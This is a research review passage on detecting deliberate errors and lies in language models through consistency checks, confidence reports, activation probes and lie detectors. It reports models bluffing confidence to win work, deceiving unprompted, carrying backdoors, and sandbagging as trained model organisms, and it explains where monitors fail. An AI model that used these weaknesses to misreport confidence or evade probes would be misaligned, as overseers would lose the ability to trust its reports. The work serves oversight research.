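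Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the training objective is not specific to knowledge. If h is any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a classifier can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the objective are zero, which is a perfect score. A classifier that has only learned whether the word count is even therefore scores as well as one that has learned the truth.

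The proof shows only that such classifiers exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training would find them. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the classifiers learned to detect which word was there, and their accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to chance. In another, the prompt described a character, Alice, who deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the classifiers, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining fairly accurate on other topics.

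The Alice result matters most for deliberate errors, because a model telling a false story may represent both the facts and the story, and both can be coherent. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency conditions to have the same weakness, since a simulated character's beliefs would satisfy them too. They admit that their classifiers may have tracked something simpler than Alice's beliefs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up, gives a plausible reason for the failures. The consistency method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the word "Yes" or "No", and then treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge.

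### The burden of a false story

There is still a good argument for asking related questions. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth, though they did not test this. For example, a model that hides a flaw in an update may also have to give false answers about which tests failed, what the error log contained and why an engineer delayed the release. Twenty related questions make 190 pairs of answers that could conflict.

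The overseer will also know the true answers to some of those questions. If the overseer has the log, the model must either contradict it or admit something that doesn't fit its story. The overseer is then testing accuracy as well as coherence, so even a coherent story can fail. Some lie detectors instead ask follow-up questions unrelated to the lie and look for patterns in the replies rather than contradictions.

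### What human liars do

Research on people only partly supports the idea that liars contradict themselves. In earlier studies of repeated interviews, liars were at least as consistent as truth tellers. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, explain that liars try to repeat what they said before, while truth tellers reconstruct the event from memory and introduce small changes. Liars also keep their stories simple to reduce the risk of contradiction, according to the review *Verbal Lie Detection*.

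Masip and colleagues designed an interview to make repetition harder. Half of their 48 students stole a wallet and then had to claim they had been doing innocent tasks that the other half had actually done. The guilty students could ask the experimenter about those tasks beforehand, but only five of the 215 questions they asked were about peripheral details, such as what was on the walls. Interviewers then asked everyone 16 specific questions, pressed them to answer quickly, and repeated the interview a week later without warning.

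Innocent students gave the same answer both times on 89% of questions, and guilty students on 71%. Consistency alone classified 69% of the students correctly. Comparing their answers with the facts separated the two groups perfectly, with innocent students right 84% of the time and guilty students 33%. The sample was small, and contrary to one prediction, the gap in consistency was larger on central questions than on peripheral ones.

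Other research supports checking answers against evidence. *Verbal Lie Detection* cites a meta-analysis of eight studies in which liars' statements fitted the interviewer's evidence less well than truth tellers' did, by about one standard deviation. A change between interviews is not always suspicious. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* reports an experiment in which details that people contradicted were only 49% accurate, but details they mentioned in one interview and left out of the next were 93% accurate. An overseer should therefore give more weight to a direct contradiction than to a missing detail.

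These results only partly apply to models. The students had a week to forget their lies, whereas a model in a single conversation can reread everything it has said and easily repeat it exactly. Checking answers against known facts applies better to models because it does not depend on the liar's memory.

### When the burden bites

Asking related questions in separate conversations keeps the model from seeing its earlier answers. This is most likely to expose a model that makes up details as it goes along, because it may make up different details in each conversation. Questions that link several facts should also help. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when they added questions about two stocks or two days together.

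Honest models also contradict themselves under the same conditions. Filbry and colleagues found violations in more than half of their cross-conversation scenarios without asking any model to lie. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to review an answer but weak evidence that the model is deceptive. To find out whether deceptive models contradict themselves more, researchers would have to ask honest and deceptive versions of a model the same questions, which none of these forecasting studies did.

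A lie is easy to keep consistent when the model can change one fact and reason from there. Suppose it falsely gives a person's birthday as 3 July. It can work out that the star sign is Cancer and calculate the person's age on any date. It doesn't need to remember a list of lies, and separate conversations will agree as long as each starts from the same false date. Better reasoning makes these calculations more reliable, so this kind of lie should become easier to maintain as models improve.

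Some falsehoods also have few consequences that anyone can check. A false claim that a video is not hateful may raise only a few related questions, all of them matters of judgement. A lie about a birthday is easier to expose, because a dated photograph of the birthday party would contradict it even if the liar gave a star sign that matched the false date.

An overseer who relies on a model for its greater knowledge will have fewer such facts to use. Forecasts are an extreme case. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so that researchers could evaluate long-range forecasters immediately. A forecaster whose answers were false but coherent could pass every check, and the overseer might not find out until 2028.

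## Asking the model how confident it is

An overseer with no facts to check an answer against can still ask the model how sure it is. Asad and colleagues had models choose from ten phrases, from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct", and scored them at even intervals from 0.05 to 0.95. An overseer who can see the model's word probabilities can instead ask the model whether the answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False".

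### Scores that reward honest reports

A proper scoring rule marks confidence reports so that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it really believes. The Brier score is one example. As a reward, it is −(r − outcome)², where r is the reported confidence and the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model thinks its answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

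−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The model's reported confidence, r, affects only the (r − p)² term of its expected score, where p is its own estimate of its chance of being right. That term is smallest when r = p. If p is 0.3, the expected score is −0.21 for a report of 0.3 and −0.57 for a report of 0.9.

This result assumes that the model cares about nothing except the score. Suppose it also gains k for each unit of confidence it reports, perhaps because people use confident answers more. It then maximizes the expected value of

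−(r − outcome)² + kr

and its best report is r = p + k/2. With p = 0.3 and k = 0.4, it reports 0.5. The exaggeration costs it 0.04 in expected score but earns it an extra 0.08 from the stake. A model that wants to look less able has a negative k, and at −0.4 it would report 0.1.

The distortion grows if the overseer scores only some of the answers and the model can't tell which. If the overseer scores a fraction f of them, the best report becomes p + k/(2f). A stake of 0.04 moves the report from 0.3 to only 0.32 if the overseer scores every answer, but to 0.5 if it scores one in ten.

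Adding the same amount to every report does limited damage. The order of the reports stays the same until they reach 1, and an overseer who knew k could subtract it. A threshold for accepting answers does more damage. Suppose the overseer accepts any answer with a reported confidence of at least 0.8, and the model gains 0.25 from acceptance. When p is below 0.8, the model does better by reporting exactly 0.8 if (0.8 − p)² is less than 0.25, that is, if p is above 0.3. It then reports the same confidence for an answer with a 35% chance of being right as for one with a 75% chance, and the overseer cannot distinguish the two by correcting the reports.

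### Training for calibrated reports

Developers can build a proper scoring rule into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model earns

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the model's stated confidence. One danger is that a model could learn to give answers it knows are wrong and report no confidence in them, which would make it perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. An answer with a probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model reports p honestly, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. If it knows the right answer, giving it with full confidence earns 1. A false answer earns 0 if the model admits that it is false, and −1 if the model claims to be certain.

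Some other proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier term, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average (0.5 + log 0.5). It would earn 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence. A developer who chose this rule could accidentally train a model to make deliberate errors.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the Brier term and measured its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence. On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the Brier term, at almost the same accuracy. On maths problems, the error was 0.26 without the term and 0.10 with it. The benefit carried over only partly to six sets of questions that the model had not trained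 on, where the error was 0.46 without the term and 0.21 with it.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence reports separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% has no calibration error, but its reports don't help the overseer choose which answers to review. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a milder version of this problem. Before calibration training, three open models reported confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they reported high confidence in wrong answers too. Training Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues reduced its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. When the trained model moved from an easier set of maths problems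 to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Wang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only adjust confidence reports that the model tries. A model that almost never reports 0.2 gets almost no feedback on when 0.2 would have scored better. They therefore fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning on examples that cover the whole range of confidence, which improved calibration and separation for five training methods.

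If a model reports confidence close to 0.9 for most answers, a deliberate error reported at 0.9 won't stand out. Training with a scoring rule requires questions that someone can grade. A model that could recognize those questions might learn to report its confidence honestly on them and inflate it on the rest.

### An agent that wants the work

Ordinary business incentives can give an AI agent a stake in the confidence it reports. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, even if the agent fails. The user can instead do the task without the agent, which always works but takes more effort than the fee is worth.

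In the version used for the experiments, the agent has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. Delegating is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%. The agent knows which kind of task it has and reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic agent tries to maximize its fees. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often it finds tasks easy. The user sees how well the agent does only after delegating. The two then play a second round with a new task.

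Honest reporting cannot last in this game. If strategic agents reported honestly, the user would take every report of high confidence as proof of an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust if it failed. In the last round, it has no reason to protect the user's trust because no rounds follow.

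A user who knows this may still delegate. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for the agent, and the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest. If strategic agents always report high confidence, two thirds of high-confidence reports come from easy tasks, and the chance of success after such a report is 62%, just enough to justify delegating. If the user thinks there is only a 40% chance that the agent is honest, the chance of success drops to 59% and the user rejects every report. If all agents were honest, the chance of success after a high-confidence report would be 85%.

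In the first round, a strategic agent weighs the current fee against keeping the user's trust for the next round. If the user would still trust it after a failure, the agent claims high confidence on every task. If a failure would end that trust, bluffing (claiming high confidence on a hard task) earns the current fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent then always bluffs on hard tasks if the current fee matters to it more than 85% as much as the next one, and otherwise bluffs on only some of them. It bluffs on more of them when the user trusts it more, because a trusting user is more likely to blame a failure on bad luck.

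The agent can also gain by reporting low confidence on an easy task, because the user never sees it fail at a task they keep for themselves. But this works only if the user treats low reports at least as favourably as high ones, which can happen only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. Sandbagging is different because a model that wants to fail a test gains directly from looking unsure, whereas the agent in this game always wants more work.

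#### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so any false report came from the incentive and not from a poor estimate of its own ability. Across 100 combinations of user trust and agent patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones, so almost all the false reports overstated its chance of success.

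In situations where a strategic agent should always bluff under the theory, the model bluffed 72% of the time. The researchers also asked it what it expected to earn from each report. In situations where the user would always delegate after a high report, its replies implied, on average, a 68% chance of delegation. When it expected one report to earn more than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. It therefore seems to hold back because it misjudges the user, not because it prefers honesty, and a model that judged the user better might bluff more.

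The distortion persisted when the model answered real maths questions and estimated its own accuracy. Its average confidence was 0.10 above its accuracy outside the game and 0.19 above it in the game. The difference in average confidence between its right and wrong answers fell from 0.29 to 0.14. Among answers with a reported confidence of at least 0.90, accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% in it. An overseer couldn't fix this by subtracting a constant from the reported confidence, because the reports had also become less informative about which answers were right.

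The researchers then calculated how much the model's behaviour in the simpler game would harm users. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains that an honest agent would bring. A user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest.

These results come from a very simple model of delegation with only two rounds, in which the user never delegates just to learn about the agent. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can stand for everything that comes later, but they also cite earlier work in which repeated dealings make an adviser more honest because it wants to build credibility. Unlike this user, overseers can have the AI model attempt tasks on which it reported low confidence, and can penalize inflated reports. The experiment used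 one language model and gave it its incentive, so it doesn't show that language models would pursue fees unprompted.

Weaker incentives may also change how often a model is confidently wrong. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) varied only whether the prompt praised caution or competence. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave fewer confident wrong answers when the prompt praised caution, and shorter, riskier answers when it praised competence.

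### Reported belief and commitment

In the Confidence Game, the confidence report earns the fee. Asad and colleagues instead tested models that gained nothing from their reports. These models often admitted that their deceptive answers were probably false.

The researchers asked the model two questions about each answer: how likely the answer is to be factually correct (belief), and how firmly the model could defend it if challenged, whether or not it is true (commitment). An honest speaker usually has similar levels of both, but a liar may be ready to defend a claim they know is false. Someone who only asks "How confident are you?" can't tell which of the two the model is reporting.

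Three open models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash) answered under five sets of instructions:

| Condition | Answer requested | Delivery requested |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Correct | Plain |
| Persuasive | Correct | Persuasive |
| Plain falsehood | False | Plain |
| Credible falsehood | False | Seemingly honest |
| Inflated falsehood | False | Maximum certainty |

The questions came from MASK, from DeceptionBench, whose scenarios pressure the model to mislead, and from a third benchmark of ethical choices. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, labeled each answer as deceptive or not based on the question, the model's reasoning and the answer, without access to the confidence reports. People who judged a sample agreed with 94% of its "deceptive" labels.

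When models followed instructions to give false answers, their average belief in those answers was between 0.05 and 0.12 for every model and benchmark. Demanding maximum certainty raised commitment but barely changed belief. On the ethical choices, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.44 under the credible falsehood instruction to 0.85 under the inflated one, while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

This evidence that belief resists pressure is weaker than it looks. The instruction was to report the highest confidence the model could justify, and the reply form labeled commitment "Confidence" and belief "Truth Confidence." A model could therefore reasonably interpret the instruction as requiring it to raise only its commitment. The model also had no reason to hide the falsehood from the people who had just asked for it.

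#### Deception that nobody requested

Models also gave deceptive answers on DeceptionBench and MASK when the instructions did not ask for false answers. Under neutral instructions, the judge labelled 47% of Qwen's DeceptionBench answers and 57% of GLM's as deceptive. In one scenario, Qwen played a salesperson who had to make a counterfeit luxury item seem authentic. It suggested describing the item so that it would seem authentic without naming a brand. It gave its answer a commitment of 0.75 and a belief of 0.05.

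| Model and benchmark | Average belief, deceptive answers | Average belief, other answers | AUROC using belief | AUROC using commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Belief was a better signal than commitment in all four cases. But GLM's average belief in its deceptive DeceptionBench answers was above 0.5, so an overseer who reviewed only answers the model called probably false would miss many of them. GPT-OSS had lower AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.68, but it produced fewer than 30 usable deceptive answers on each benchmark. Asad and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.99 when they combine all five conditions. Those scores partly reflect how easy it is to tell from the reports which instruction the model received,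 so the table is a better guide to everyday oversight.

A low score on the belief question may sometimes mean that the model disapproves of its answer, since some answers, such as a sales strategy or an ethical choice, are not factually correct or incorrect. MASK avoids much of this problem because its items concern factual statements, and the belief question still did well there.

People seem to respond more to what commitment measures. Annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the models' reports, and in 37 of 47 cases they chose the answer with higher commitment as the one more likely to influence them. Training can also raise commitment with little effect on belief. Fine-tuning Qwen on about 22,000 unethical choices, with no confidence reports in the training examples, made it more committed to its answers on DeceptionBench and MASK but hardly changed its average belief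 under neutral instructions.

#### Asking again in a fresh context

A model that has just read an instruction to answer falsely may report low belief only because it is repeating the instruction. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed the same model each question and answer in a new conversation, without the original instructions, its reasoning or its earlier reports.

The models mostly still reported low belief in their deceptive answers. On the ethical choices, Qwen and GPT-OSS again rated their instructed falsehoods at about 0.05. On the other two benchmarks, belief in instructed falsehoods usually rose but stayed between 0.07 and 0.27. When Qwen and GLM deceived without being told to, their average belief in those answers was 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers. The models were therefore not just repeating an instruction, although they may have picked up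 clues from the wording of the answers.

How the overseer asks can change the result. In the fresh context, GLM's stated belief averaged 0.56 for deceptive DeceptionBench answers and 0.81 for the others. When the researchers instead compared its probabilities for "True" and "False", the averages were 0.89 and 0.93, so the two groups were hardly separated.

### False answers that the model rates as true

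Reported belief did much worse on some backdoored models that were trained to answer falsely when the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. Asad and colleagues took these models from Liars' Bench and tested them on yes-or-no questions, using a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp as the cue. Six of the twelve combinations of model and cue worked reliably enough to test, and they produced 877 false answers.

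Average belief in those answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.87 and was highest in the Gemma and Qwen models that responded to a female name. In five of the six combinations, low belief still helped separate false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85. In the sixth, the Qwen model with the female-name cue, the AUROCs were 0.53 for belief, 0.50 for commitment and 0.45 for the average probability of the words the model wrote, so none of the three signals did much better than guessing.

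The same Qwen base model behaved very differently when its training linked false answers to another cue, an informal greeting. Its average belief in those answers was 0.45, and the AUROC was 0.85. Similar training on the same base model can therefore lead it to rate its false answers as either doubtful or true, and an overseer could not easily predict which.

The judge labelled only 11% to 25% of these models' false answers as deceptive, and in their reasoning the models usually treated the false answer as correct. Both findings also fit the researchers' view that the models behave as though they believe the falsehood.

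### When a model will admit that its answer is false

Two conditions explain most of the difference between these results. Asking works if the model still treats its answer as false and has no reason to hide this.

| | The model treats its answer as false | The model treats its answer as true |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to misreport belief | Low belief, so the overseer gets a warning | High belief, as in the worst backdoored models |
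| A reason to misreport belief | Possibly high belief, but neither study tested this | High belief is likely, unless the model wants to look unsure |

A model that makes a deliberate error treats its answer as false. The deception experiments gave such a model a reason to mislead the reader, but no reason to mislead whoever asked what it believed. The model playing the counterfeit seller could help fool customers and still report to the researchers that its answer was probably incorrect.

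If the overseer uses reported belief to choose which answers to review, a model trying to get a false answer accepted would also have an incentive to report high belief in it, because a low report would send the answer to a human. The closest evidence is from the Confidence Game, where a model could win work by claiming high confidence and did so for most tasks it expected to fail. But that model was exaggerating its chance of success, not defending an answer it knew was false. Asad and colleagues did not test models trained to misreport their belief.

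For now, there is good reason to review an answer when the model reports low confidence in it, but high reported confidence is weak evidence that the answer is honest.

Asking in a fresh context may remove some of the incentive to misreport, because that incentive may have come from an instruction or role that the new context leaves out. This would help less against a model that acquired its goal in training. Such a model could infer from the question and the false answer that its goal is served if the overseer believes the answer, and report high confidence again.

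## Reading confidence from the model's internal activations

An overseer with access to the model's internals can use a probe to estimate the model's confidence from its activations, instead of relying on the confidence it reports.

### How to build a confidence probe

The overseer collects questions with known answers, has the model answer them, and labels each answer right or wrong. For each answer, the overseer also saves the activations from one layer of the network at one position in the text, often the answer's last word. These activations are a list of a few thousand numbers, called h.

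A classifier learns to predict the label from the numbers. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the answer is right as

c = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each number, and b is a learned constant. A simpler rule works about as well. *The Confidence Manifold* averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then judged each new answer by which average its activations were closer to. On GPT-2, a small early language model, 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the full-data AUROC.

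Next, the overseer calibrates the probe on questions that were not in its training data. One common method, temperature scaling, divides w · h + b by a constant. Suppose this sum is 3 for some answers, which gives each a 95% estimated chance of being right, but only 82% of them are right. Dividing by 2 turns 3 into 1.5 and the estimate into 82%. Dividing every answer's sum by the same constant keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Finally, the overseer chooses a threshold and reviews every answer that scores below it.

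A probe often fails on a new kind of question. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on one set of questions and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several sets together raised the AUROCs to 0.73 to 0.91. The overseer therefore needs labelled examples that resemble the answers the probe will score, and examples of deliberate errors are hard to get.

### What different probes learn to predict

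The same procedure produces a different probe if the labels change. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict how much a model's sampled answers disagree. For each question, they saved the activations from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They labelled the entropy as high or low and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the activations. The probe needs activations from only one answer, or even just the question, so it takes far less compute than sampling.

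Training such a probe doesn't require knowing the right answers. On unfamiliar tasks, it also did better than probes trained on correctness, though not as well as actual sampling. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is because uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. But the probe has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because it would predict low entropy for a falsehood that the model always repeats.

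| Probe | Label used in training | Likely reading of a deliberate error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Whether the model's answer is right | High confidence if the probe tracks certainty, low if it tracks the facts |
| Semantic entropy | Whether repeated answers differ in meaning | Low entropy if the model would repeat the falsehood |
| Truth | Whether a statement is true | False, if the probe tracks the facts |
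| Deception | Whether the model is being honest or deceptive | Deceptive, if the error resembles the lies used in training |

### Certainty about the words or knowledge of the facts

A confidence probe learns from ordinary answers, where certainty and knowledge usually go together. When a model knows the answer, it is settled on what to write, and what it writes matches what it knows. When it is guessing, neither is true. A probe can therefore predict correctness well by tracking either one. A deliberate error separates the two:

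| | Settled on its answer | Answer matches what it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer, given honestly | Yes | Yes |
| Guess | No | No |
| Deliberate error | Yes | No |

The probe will give a deliberately false answer a high confidence score if it tracks how firmly the model has settled on that answer, but a low score if it tracks whether the answer matches the information available to the model. The overseer can't determine which to expect from the probe's accuracy on honest answers.

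Some evidence suggests that probes follow the model's choice of answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) applied a fixed probe to Qwen2.5-7B during dialogues and found that the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations were more informative about a model's own decisions than about correctness. Compared with features of the prompt, activations improved predictions of whether a model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 percentage points, but improved predictions of correctness by only about 3 points or less, which was within the noise. The paper's explanation is that the model's activations must encode whether it will refuse, because the model decides that itself, but they need not encode whether its answer is correct.

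By that reasoning, a decision to answer falsely should also leave a trace in the activations. But a confidence probe isn't trained to detect that trace, because its training examples contain no such decisions.

#### A probe that gets the truth backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this ambiguity can badly mislead an overseer. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. Each prompt sets a new code in which one letter means 0 and another means 1, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the letter the model is about to output.

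Jayabahu trained a probe to read the secret value using only conversations with allies. The model is always supposed to tell allies the true value, so the training data are identical for a probe of the truth and a probe of the expected answer. With rivals, the model is supposed to report the opposite value, so a probe that tracks the expected answer reads the opposite of the true value. In those conversations, its AUROCs for the truth and the expected answer must add up to 1.

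In a Gemma model that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to every rival, a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth at the final layer. Another probe scored 0.006 on the same activations, and an overseer who relied on it could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had stopped representing the truth.

Testing on honest conversations did not reveal the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave a Llama model differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. When the model was given one of these wordings, a probe trained on that wording and a probe trained on another both scored perfectly on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080, meaning it mostly got the truth backwards, while the second had an AUROC of 0.986. An overseer can't fix the problem by reversing every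 score, because probes trained on conversations with allies don't always get the truth backwards.

The result is encouraging because it shows that the truth can still be read from a lying model's activations. But the prompt stated the secret value, so the successful probe may have only picked up a copy of it. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation still reached 1.000 in some models, but only in later layers, and none of the models in that harder test lied reliably. The successful probes were also trained on about twice as many examples, including lies labelled with the true value. An overseer who has not yet caught a model lying may have no such examples.

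Deception probes have a related problem when their training examples come from telling a model to be honest or deceptive, because a probe can learn to recognize the instruction. Jayabahu found that probes could separate the two instructions even when the model's response stated no value. High accuracy on instructed lies may therefore be weak evidence that a probe can detect lies that have another cause.

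### How much the activations add

A probe is worth the extra access only if activations contain information that the model's outputs lack. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, argue that they do. They averaged the difference between a model's activations on right and wrong answers to fifty questions, and used the result to choose among multiple-choice options. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this method scored 38 to 52 percentage points higher than choosing the option with the highest output probability, across five small models.

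Their gains were smaller on science questions, where output probabilities do better than on TruthfulQA. On trivia questions, the method chose among five answers a model had written and was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the difference in format between those answers and the science questions they had used to set up the method.

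Other comparisons also find modest gains. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a confidence probe on long solutions to mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 0.81 for two Qwen3 models, compared with 0.77 and 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that probes matched or beat output-based confidence before calibration but generally had higher calibration error after it. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations early in a model's reasoning add little when comparing across questions once you know how hard each question is, although they still help to separate two answers to the same question.

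Probes have a clearer advantage over stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe was well calibrated on factual questions where a reasoning model's stated confidence was too high. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected that a calculation was running on corrupted intermediate steps, but the model's stated confidence reflected only whether the final output looked plausible. Activations can therefore contain evidence of a problem that the model's stated confidence does not reflect.

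For honest errors, overlap between the information in activations and in output probabilities mostly means that the overseer can save money by checking only one of them. The overlap is more worrying for deliberate errors, because if a probe gets most of its accuracy from the same certainty that makes an output probable, it will also give a high confidence score to a deliberate falsehood that the model is very likely to output.

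#### Errors that a confidence probe misses

A probe can perform well on average and still miss most errors of a particular kind. Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong solutions by restarting the model from points along its reasoning and counting how often it then reached the right answer. In some solutions, the model could recover up to a particular step but almost never after it. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model missed 81% of these errors, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that stayed recoverable throughout.

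The probe was still well calibrated overall because wrong solutions were a minority of the data. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, instead assigned higher confidence to the recoverable errors. Which errors get low confidence therefore depends partly on how the probe is trained.

These were honest errors, but a model could deliberately fail a mathematics question by making one plausible mistake and reasoning soundly from there. If a confidence probe misses four out of five honest errors with a similar structure, there is little reason to expect it to catch the deliberate ones.

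### Four detectors and 31 models told to lie

The most direct way to catch deliberate errors is to train on lies. Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors, including two deception probes.

- The Apollo probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It learns from activations on short factual statements that the model processes under instructions to be honest or deceptive. To judge an answer, it averages its score over all the words.
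- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". Its training examples include models that lie and confess and models that lie and deny it, so the reply alone is not enough to get the right result.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 fixed yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. For each, it records how much more probable "yes" is than "no", and a classifier looks for patterns in the 50 numbers. The method, which Pacchiardi and colleagues published in 2023, relies on lying having some effect on the model's later replies. It uses output probabilities, not activations.
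- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning and rates how likely it is that the model lied.

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on models instructed to lie. They used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and 64 prompts that gave it a reason to lie, such as pressure or a role to play. Half of the 64 prompts also included an instruction to keep up the lie if challenged. The 31 models ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

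All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and capability. This suggests that lies do not automatically become harder to detect as models improve. But the models were following instructions, and some of the role-playing prompts may have led them to adopt the false belief instead of lying.

Even on instructed lies, the choice of threshold can greatly change the result. On one set of role-playing scenarios, a discrepancy in how the code set the threshold raised the earlier probe's detection rate from 73.2% to at least 96%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described using each answer's average score, but their code pooled the scores of individual words from all the answers.

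### Models trained to lie

The detectors did much worse on the 13 model organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide a behaviour. The medians below compare them with instructed lies on the same base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
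| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If a detector flags 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 means it catches 71% of lies, and 0.52 means it catches 5%.

The AUROCs fell less, so part of the problem was the threshold. The Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its threshold, set on replies to everyday requests, no longer separated the two. An overseer could choose a better threshold using labelled lies from the same model, but would again need to have caught the model lying.

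The organisms gave some evidence of holding the beliefs they denied. One organism, trained to believe that the user is female, used feminine word endings when it translated a sentence about going to the bakery into French, then denied knowing the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered, the two versions of this organism built on Qwen 3.6 behaved as intended 78% of the time. The organisms that underperform in mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions.

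Training was not the only reason for the fall. Cooney and colleagues also prompted the untrained base model to behave like the gender organisms. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector scored 0.50 and 0.51, so they failed on this kind of lie even when it came from an instruction. Both were trained on false factual claims, whereas this lie was a denial of knowledge. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so training probably caused its lower score on the trained one.

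The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is partly because, when making the organisms, the researchers kept only examples where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. A model that lied without writing down its reasons would give the judge much less evidence.

Asking a model follow-up questions is also a poor way to detect lies if the model is unreliable about its own behaviour. When asked about four hidden behaviours it did not have, Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many earlier model organisms, confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

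### Probes trained on many more lies

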